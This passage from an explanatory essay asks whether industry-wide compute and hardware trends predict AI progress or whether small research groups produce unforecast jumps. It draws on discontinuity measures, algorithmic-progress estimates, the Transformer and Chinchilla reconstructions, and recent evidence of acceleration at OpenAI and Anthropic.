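# Small research communities and the breakthroughs that compute and hardware trends do not predict

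## What the question is and how a jump in progress is measured

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing the past curve of some measured quantity. In artificial intelligence (AI), the quantities are mostly industry-wide figures: the computing power companies use to train models, the money they spend, and the rate at which chips and methods become more efficient. Forecasters who use this method expect the next few years to follow from the last few. A rival view holds that the decisive advances are ideas, which usually come from a handful of people and don't show up in industry-wide figures until they work.

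Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports the arguments for both views from a long exchange between the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. One argument is that whoever can build an impressive machine this year could probably have built a slightly worse one last year, so a new invention should seldom arrive without weaker forerunners. The other is that some inventions are not larger versions of anything that came before. For example, a nuclear bomb either works or doesn't, so there was no slightly worse one before the first to give warning.

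### The basic terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. A method's compute multiplier is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. With a multiplier of 3, a developer can use 10²⁶ FLOP to reach performance that used to take 3 × 10²⁶.

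Some multipliers change with the amount of compute, and they usually grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of Experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of input, might have a multiplier of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. Such methods, called scale-dependent innovations, complicate the idea that small groups produce breakthroughs, because a team that can afford only the smaller run would see a gain of only 10% and might reasonably drop the method.

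A paradigm is the basic method that most work in a field builds on. The current paradigm in AI is to train large Transformers on text. Eight people working at Google published the Transformer, a neural network design, in 2017. A forecaster who is good at predicting progress within a paradigm could still be unable to predict when the next one will arrive.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At present, a doubling takes about 25 years. A slow takeoff would give researchers time to test systems just short of human ability, and governments time to react. A fast one would give little warning, so any safety measures would have to be ready beforehand.

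### Why forecasters and regulators care

If industry-wide totals for compute and hardware are enough to predict most AI progress, then someone who knows which data centres will open in 2028 knows roughly what AI will be able to do that year. If progress depends more on a few people's ideas, a forecast based on those totals may be accurate for years and then fail. It could underestimate progress when someone has a new idea, or overestimate it when current methods stop producing gains and nobody has a replacement.

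Several proposals for slowing AI development rely on monitoring compute. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they divide up their compute, that independent auditors verify the figures, and that the share used to make models more capable be capped. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) draft a definition of what such a limit should cover and treat activities that need little compute as negligible. The limit would therefore deliberately exclude working out an idea on a whiteboard, but it would cover testing the idea at full scale, so it might still slow the step that matters.

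In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report, he warned that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ alone could exclude capable models, and Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. One reply concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed. Vladimir Nesov was less alarmed, replying that the strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶, and that even after a threefold gain in efficiency a developer might still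 need that much to match them.

The disclosure is weaker evidence for the small-group view than it may look, because the models came out of one of the largest AI companies and McCandlish stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. He showed that the size of a single training run is a poor gauge of how capable the model will be, but not that a team without a data centre could have found the same methods.

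### A small team, a small field, a small group in a large company

A small team is a few people working on one project, regardless of how many other groups have the same goal. Alcock and Brown were a small team when they made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a modified bomber in 1919. But they were competing in something close to a crowded field, where many well-funded groups pursue the same goal. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) recounts that a newspaper had offered a large cash prize for the flight. Several competitors were preparing to fly, so anyone following the contest knew that somebody would try soon.

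In a small field, few people anywhere work on the approach, so obvious improvements may go untried for years, which would be surprising in a race for a prize. A small field can still be expensive. The transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866 seem to have depended heavily on one promoter, Cyrus West Field, who led all five attempts and kept raising money after enthusiasm had faded. The attempts still required ships, companies and more than a thousand miles of cable.

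A small group inside a large company differs from an independent team because the company supplies its machines, data and engineers. The Transformer's inventors were such a group. An independent team may need little compute, but a group like this often needs more, and its compute is already counted in the industry totals. Someone inspecting large clusters would find the group's computers but learn nothing about its idea.

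Outsiders often cannot tell in what sense a research community is small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the technical report on a model that rose above the company's earlier trend, attributes the rise to "specific human research advances" made without meaningful help from AI. Anthropic withheld the details as research-sensitive, so readers cannot tell whether five people made those advances or two hundred.

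### Counting a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump on some measure equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. The research group AI Impacts used this measure in a survey of technology trends. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years it would take to get from the last known value to the new one at the earlier yearly rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now jumps to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

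For a quantity that grows by a percentage, the calculation uses logarithms:

years of discontinuity = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth rate) − years elapsed

On a measure growing 5% a year, a sudden doubling gives ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 14 years. The answer is very sensitive to the earlier growth rate, as a few cases with no time elapsed make plain:

| Earlier growth per year | A sudden doubling equals | Sudden leap needed to equal ten years |
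|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.1-fold |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6-fold |
| 50% | 1.7 years | 58-fold |
| 200% (tripling) | 0.6 years | 59,000-fold |

AI Impacts counted a jump as substantial if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if it equaled at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit bridges and ships, but some AI measures roughly triple every year. On such a measure, an invention could transform how people use the technology and still amount to far less than ten years of progress.

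Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, progress that only brings a neglected field back to its expected level would not count as a discontinuity. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected gain at once, the discontinuity is zero.

The rest of the measurement depends on judgement. For each data point, the researchers chose which past period to use as the trend and whether to model it as linear or exponential, then took the average rate over that period. A point far from the trend is weak evidence of a jump when the earlier data are sparse or irregular, so they used "robust" only for clear departures from a well-established trend.

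### Which measure, and which past curve

Progress in even a simple machine like the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, can be measured in many ways. AI Impacts lists eight, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning and the number of injuries. An invention can greatly improve one measure without improving another. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was far faster than a ship, which took over a week, but Grace estimates that the ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

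The Eiffel Tower is a more extreme case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, and 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time. Before the tower, nobody had built anything more than a fifth taller than the tallest pyramid. The earlier rate of progress was therefore close to zero, and dividing the jump in height by that rate gives a huge number of years.

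The choice of curve matters as much. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships. But the growth of naval ships had been closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward a date at which it becomes infinite. The *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

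Measures of AI progress have the same problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lower loss is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. A plot of loss would therefore miss the large gain from GPT-4o to o1 that appears on the index.

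The measures divide in a similar way for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected organisations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on exploiting known software flaws, and puts the model about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. No good test existed for finding flaws in the first place. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, so Epoch AI drew no conclusion about the size of the advance in finding flaws.

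Whether a model looks like a jump also depends on which other models it is compared with. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, relates an analysis by Ramez Naam in which Mythos breaks the trend of Anthropic's own models but not that of the industry, because Claude had been behind OpenAI and was now slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, doubts that the analysis is meaningful. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that by November 2026 the publicly released models could pass for a steady trend with one step at Mythos, but that adding unreleased models to the chart showed continuing acceleration.

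### Missing the date, the size or the source

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend can be wrong about a breakthrough's date, its size, or where it comes from. On a smooth curve, errors in date and size are equivalent, because a model that arrives seven months early is also seven months of progress better than expected. The two errors can differ when an invention has to cross a threshold. Grace suspects that Field's persistence brought the Atlantic telegraph forward by years, but it would have made little difference to how much faster the cable carried messages than ships did.

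In 1957, intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to 24 minutes. Someone extrapolating aircraft speeds would have missed this jump. Grace argues that an observer could still have forecast it, because rocket speeds were climbing faster than aircraft speeds and a ballistic missile has to fly at thousands of knots to cross an ocean. A discontinuity on one measure therefore doesn't prove that extrapolation fails, since people sometimes extrapolate the wrong trend.

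A breakthrough can also come from an unexpected source yet stay fairly close to the existing trend. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at about 30 kelvin. Physicists had not expected such a material to superconduct, but the temperature at which it did was not wildly above the earlier trend. Industry totals can also hide a change of source. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the combined revenue of leading AI companies, which looks close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart, even though OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.

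So a trend may hold for decades even if every step along it came from a few people whom nobody was watching. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know how capable AI will be in 2028, but it is a serious problem for a regulator who has to decide whose computers to inspect.

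## How far compute and hardware totals predict AI progress

The training compute of notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, training compute grows more than a thousandfold in five years.

Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. The same paper assumes that hardware improves 32-fold in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year, in line with Moore's law. If computing per dollar improves at about that rate, better hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute (on a logarithmic scale). The rest comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer. That larger share depends on what investors will fund, so it could stop growing more suddenly than chip improvement, which has been fairly regular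 for decades.

The number of chips only partly indicates what they can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold.

### How closely abilities have followed a curve

Single tests are a poor basis for a long trend, because models often go from failing a test to nearly acing it within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that each model has a single level of ability, C, and each test a single difficulty, D, and that the score depends on the gap between them:

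score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because the sets of tests used for different models overlap, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common.

The ability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference in ability between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers used no release dates or compute figures in the fit, so the method did not impose the straight-line trend.

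The scale also agrees fairly well with a very different measure. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures, and checked it on the rest. The correlation was high, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit).

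This supports trend extrapolation, although the resulting forecasts are imprecise. Continuing the line to October 2028 gives a time horizon of 17 weeks for the tasks models can manage, but even if the line stays straight, the interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

A single number also doesn't show how models differ across tasks. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a coding test and worse on one that uses images. GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, with a score of 166, and led in mathematics but not in software engineering, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

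The more serious problem is that the line does not show what caused the rise in ability. Compute, training data and research staff all grew during the same years, and methods improved, so a steady rise is compatible with either view of where progress comes from. To separate these effects, researchers have to estimate how much of the rise remains after accounting for compute.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

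That remainder is what researchers call algorithmic progress. The name is a bit of a misnomer, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, because it includes gains from better data as well as from better algorithms. The published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year:

| Estimate | Years covered | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Compute needed in pretraining, the first stage of training | about 3-fold |
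| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | up to 2025 | Compute needed for a given level on the combined scale | about 6-fold |
| Catch-up estimate, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Least compute needed to match a level that others had reached | 16- to 60-fold |

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated from several hundred language models that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, or fell 2.83-fold a year, and put the total gain at 22,000-fold. The estimate is now mostly historical because it ends in 2023 and leaves out the later stages of training, where much of the progress since then took place.

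The estimate may also be too high for its own period. In historical data, the models with the most compute also tend to have the newest methods, so a statistical fit can misattribute the effect of one to the other. Whitfill (2025), as described by Gundlach and colleagues, thinks that correcting for this might cut the total by about a factor of ten. Over a decade, that would lower the yearly rate only from about 2.8 to 2.2.

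The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures a different quantity, how quickly the compute needed to match a level of ability falls once somebody has reached it. The analysis draws a line through the models that were the most compute-efficient of their time and includes gains from post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Unlike the first developer to reach a level of ability, later ones know that it is reachable and can copy published methods. A catch-up rate of 60× per year therefore doesn't mean that the frontier moves as if developers had 60 times the compute each year.

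Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drive much of the result. They added that developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the tests, and that test questions leak into training data over time. The author accepted tuning and leakage as important limitations but was less willing to exclude training in step-by-step reasoning, arguing that, like the Transformer, it is a new method that improves models and so counts as algorithmic progress. However, the author granted that reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so comparing models by training compute alone may be unfair.

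Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes DeepSeek-V3, a strong model from a Chinese company that had to economise because export controls limited its access to the best chips. The final training run still took 2.788 million GPU hours, or more than 300 years on a single chip, so DeepSeek-V3 is better evidence about efficient followers than about small teams.

### A tenfold invention on a steep curve

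Suppose that compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Their product, sometimes called effective compute, grows 12.3-fold. A new method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten is then worth

12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 12.3 ≈ 11 months

of ordinary progress. With the sixfold estimate of efficiency, it is worth less than nine months. A tenfold invention would be among the largest in the history of the field, yet on AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, it falls far short of the ten years that count as substantial. To reach ten years on this curve, a single invention would have to be worth about 80 billion-fold.

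An 11-month jump would stand out if one company made it all at once, because the ten best models in the Rosetta Stone data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or some four months of trend. But an invention seldom delivers its full gain at once. The first version is usually rough, its developers try it on small models, and competitors copy it while others are still improving it, so the gain can be spread over several releases by several companies. From 2012 to 2023, compute rose by about seven orders of magnitude and estimated efficiency by more than four, so on a chart of the whole period a tenfold gain is one order of magnitude out of about eleven.

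One invention every 25 months, each raising efficiency tenfold, would be enough to produce the entire threefold yearly trend in efficiency. A hundred small improvements a year could also produce it, and after smoothing, the two histories would look much the same. Telling them apart requires removing the methods from a model and measuring how much each contributed.

### Taking a modern Transformer apart

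To measure how individual components affect the compute a language model needs, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version: the activation function, position encoding, normalisation, learning-rate schedule or optimiser. They then measured how much compute each version of the model needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A component's compute multiplier is the ratio of the compute needed with the old component to the compute needed with the new one.

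Most of the multipliers were small. Changes to the activation function and position encoding helped a little, and the common learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Normalisation and the choice of optimiser mattered more, but each still had a multiplier below two.

The researchers then tested whether these gains multiply. Their baseline was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the design that Transformers replaced, which processes text one piece at a time. The product of the separate gains, including the gain from switching from the LSTM, was 21.7-fold, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold. Some of the improvements evidently overlap, so a developer who already uses one gains less from adding another. An estimate that combines published claims for many small inventions could therefore be much too high.

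Some changes were hard to test in this way, so the team took figures from other research. These were about 2-fold for Mixture of Experts, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers, the programs that cut text into pieces. Multiplying these figures by the gains the team measured itself gives 76-fold. The estimate from 2024 was 22,000-fold, about 290 times as large.

To look for it, they trained models of different sizes. The Transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the LSTMs from 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They also included a "retro" Transformer with four newer components replaced by older versions. All the models used the same text and tokeniser, and the team tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

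For each design, prediction error fell smoothly as compute grew. After subtracting a floor that no model can get below, the fitted curves for the error were:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Retro Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The exponents matter most because they determine how quickly error falls as compute increases. The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the newer components helped by a similar factor at every size tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so its disadvantage grows with compute. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives a 77-fold gap.

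### The Chinchilla correction

The other innovation that depended on scale was a corrected rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that demonstrated it. Later work traced the error in the 2020 recommendation to small test models, a failure to count some of the parameters and a fixed warm-up period in training.

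Correcting the mistake mattered more as compute grew. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives the correction a multiplier of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³. A group with a small budget could have followed either recipe without noticing much difference. In this case, the field's largest spenders had both the most to gain from finding the error and the best chance of seeing it.

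Gundlach and colleagues then extended all their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Compute multiplier | Share of the total gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times larger than the reconstructed total, and the researchers suggest that data, tokenisers, many minor innovations or errors in their own exponents could explain the difference.

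### How one invention can look like steady yearly progress

When two designs have different exponents, the advantage of the better one depends on how much compute the developer has. From the fitted curves, the compute an LSTM would need, divided by the compute a Transformer needs for the same performance, grows in proportion to

C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

where C is the compute of the Transformer. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the Transformer's multiplier about 2.4-fold. If developers use 4.1 times as much compute every year, the multiplier rises about 1.7-fold a year, even if nobody has had a new idea since 2017. Anyone comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would record steady algorithmic progress.

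Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on the baseline. They take a series of Transformers with Mixture of Experts, each trained with more compute than the last. Efficiency grows about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant twofold gain when the same models are compared with ordinary Transformers.

Davidson argues that the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs matters less inside an AI company. A company probably compares its newest methods with those it used a few months ago, at roughly the model size it now trains. Both use Transformers, so the lead over LSTMs does not affect the comparison. His argument depends on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

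These results support both sides of the dispute over small groups. Almost three quarters of the reconstructed gain comes from the Transformer, a single design by eight people, so progress was far more concentrated than a smooth yearly rate suggests. But most of its value appeared only as developers increased compute, and industry totals include those increases. A forecaster in 2018 could have predicted progress well by extending the new curve, without understanding the Transformer.

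A forecaster in 2016 who knew exactly how fast compute would grow, but expected LSTMs to remain the standard design, would have made a forecast for 2023 that was too low by a factor of about 350. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, that is a delay of roughly four years. Compute totals were a good guide to what the new paradigm would yield, but not to whether a new paradigm would replace LSTMs.

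The findings also imply that an independent team is at a disadvantage. At around 10¹⁶ FLOP, total algorithmic progress may have been only 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. Small developers have benefited much less from new methods than large developers have, and they are less likely to recognise a good method. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large models better.

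### Extrapolating from very small models

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 1.2 billion tokens. Its training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 352-fold figure applies to runs about 65,000 times larger, and no one trained an LSTM at that scale to check it.

Small errors in the exponents grow large over such a distance. When the researchers changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder way of making the same change gave a range of 17-fold to more than two million-fold. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction made up most of the total in every version, so that finding is much better supported than the figure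 of 3,360.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Many used to think that a simple optimiser called SGD was inherently worse for Transformers than its rival Adam, until later work found only a very small difference with the right settings. Similar tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. Other estimates of the Transformer's advantage are lower than 352-fold, but they mostly apply to smaller models. The 2024 paper gives 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues (2025) give 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 10- to 50-fold "at large scale" is harder to reconcile with the extrapolation.

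The experiments cover methods only up to 2023 and measure only how efficiently a model learns to predict text. They exclude reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success, and training models to reason at length before answering. Some of the inventions they include also had benefits that a compute multiplier can't measure, such as making large training runs less likely to fail.

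### Byrnes's reading and the objections to it

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses an earlier version of these results to argue that replacing LSTMs with Transformers made a huge difference, which grew with scale, and that there has been little comparable progress since. He thinks developers have always tuned their models carefully, so their settings were close to the best available. The one important exception, he says, was the recipe that the Chinchilla work corrected. He thinks that error lasted so long partly because it did little harm until training runs became very large.

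Byrnes also points out that trend data count some inventions as growth in compute. As chips get faster and developers connect more of them, keeping the chips busy takes a lot of work. Byrnes compares this to the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll, who has to run to stay in the same place. If a company trains a larger model this year while using the same fraction of its chips' capacity as last year, an outsider will record growth in compute and no algorithmic progress, even though engineers may have had to invent a good deal to make that growth possible.

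The main objection to his reading concerns post-training. Companies have learned to fine-tune models on examples, train them on human preferences and reward them for answers that a program can check. A small model trained in these ways can outperform a much larger one that wasn't, and rewards for checkable answers made it possible for models to do advanced mathematics and long programming tasks. If these methods count as algorithmic progress, there was a great deal of it after 2022. The catch-up estimates of 16- to 60-fold include them.

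Better data are another difficulty. One study cited by Gundlach and colleagues claims a tenfold gain in efficiency from its dataset alone, although most of the historical web datasets it examined were within threefold of each other. Byrnes's account works best as a description of pretraining up to 2023, but it is a weak basis for forecasting because the largest change in the trend came from outside pretraining.

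### The faster trend since 2024

In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* used four measures to test whether progress had sped up since 2023. It found strong evidence of acceleration in Epoch AI's general index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth measure, a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

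The best fit across the three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise new rate. It also could not isolate the cause, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months.

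The change of slope is harder for trend extrapolation to handle than a one-time gain. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On the curve worked out above, a gain of that size moves progress ahead by 11 months but leaves the rate unchanged. If the slope doubles, each year adds an extra year of progress at the old rate, so a forecaster who misses the change falls further behind the longer it lasts.

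*METR Time Horizons* reports that METR, a nonprofit, originally found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or rose about 3.3-fold a year. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points for the faster rate. After it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, its estimate was closer to tenfold a year. The author attributes the speedup to developers rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning. That compute started from a small base, so it could grow much faster than total compute for a while. The author therefore expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of total compute.

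If that explanation is right, industry compute totals did not show the change because they combined two uses of compute. Pretraining loss figures from the two companies fit this explanation. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but IT之家 reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and o1 but scored 149, well above both.

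OpenAI's pretraining curve also bent, about two years later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the company's figures for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, so most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must have come from post-training and reasoning.

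The later bend is less certain than it looks from the factor of seven. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Even so, someone following only pretraining loss would have seen an acceleration in 2026 and missed the one in 2024, which the general index showed.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

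METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far of whether compute growth explains an acceleration. Over 11 weeks, METR examined internal test scores, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had been roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

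The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubling. Training compute was still growing, however, and that growth may have accounted for much of the ordinary progress. Todd had earlier listed an unusually large increase in compute among the innocent explanations for a strong result, and METR's data are evidence against that explanation for Anthropic as a whole.

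METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were more important in late 2025. The evidence for AI's share is weaker. Employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that METR considers the figure unreliable. The company had also been hiring. In interviews, staff described AI mainly as an assistant that did not yet contribute autonomously to the most crucial parts of training.

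The size of the acceleration also depends on the analysis. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) gives a range of 1.1- to 2.9-fold depending on how the tests are treated, and a figure of 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's further caveats that the gain might not extend to messy tasks that are hard to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. The measurements are also becoming harder to make, as METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues acknowledge in a later report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

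A competing explanation, which does not involve help from AI assistants, is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, by looking at each company separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the frontier might now be moving at four times its original speed. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by about the same amount.

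The objection is good and fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is less convincing for the following year if Anthropic's newest internal models are improving even faster, but outsiders have only a few data points for them. If reinforcement learning is responsible for the faster progress at each company, the rate might fall back as the method matures. But if AI assistance is responsible, each improvement in the models helps produce the next, and extrapolating even the faster straight line will underestimate progress.

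### Kaplan's statement on algorithms and compute

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose scaling recipe the Chinchilla work had corrected, made a stronger claim than METR had. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He added that outside estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have typically been too high, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

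Outsiders have had little information about how much compute individual training runs use. *Over eight months of progress in two*, for example, guesses from Anthropic's total supply of chips that Claude Mythos Preview took around 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic has disclosed runs below 10²⁶ FLOP. Mythos could be an exception, but the disclosure shows that a company's stock of chips is a poor basis for estimating any one training run, because the company also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers.

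If such guesses are systematically too high, they also affect estimates of algorithmic progress. When researchers compare models' abilities with their compute, they attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. If they believe a new model took 10²⁶ FLOP when it really took 10²⁵, and they have the correct figure for an older model, they will understate the improvement in methods by a factor of ten. The error is likely to be largest for recent models whose developers no longer publish their compute.

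Kaplan's account also limits how much of the current pace of progress the findings of Gundlach and colleagues can explain. In their reconstruction, an old invention yields larger gains as training runs grow. This effect can't by itself double the pace of progress when the growth of training compute has not accelerated. Something newer must have contributed, whether in reinforcement learning, data, pretraining methods or the way Anthropic's researchers work. METR's researchers had access to data on headcount and on which staff were responsible for which advances, which could show whether a few people made the difference. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, including, according to Xataka, the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms.

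## Why a field with few researchers might jump and a crowded one might not

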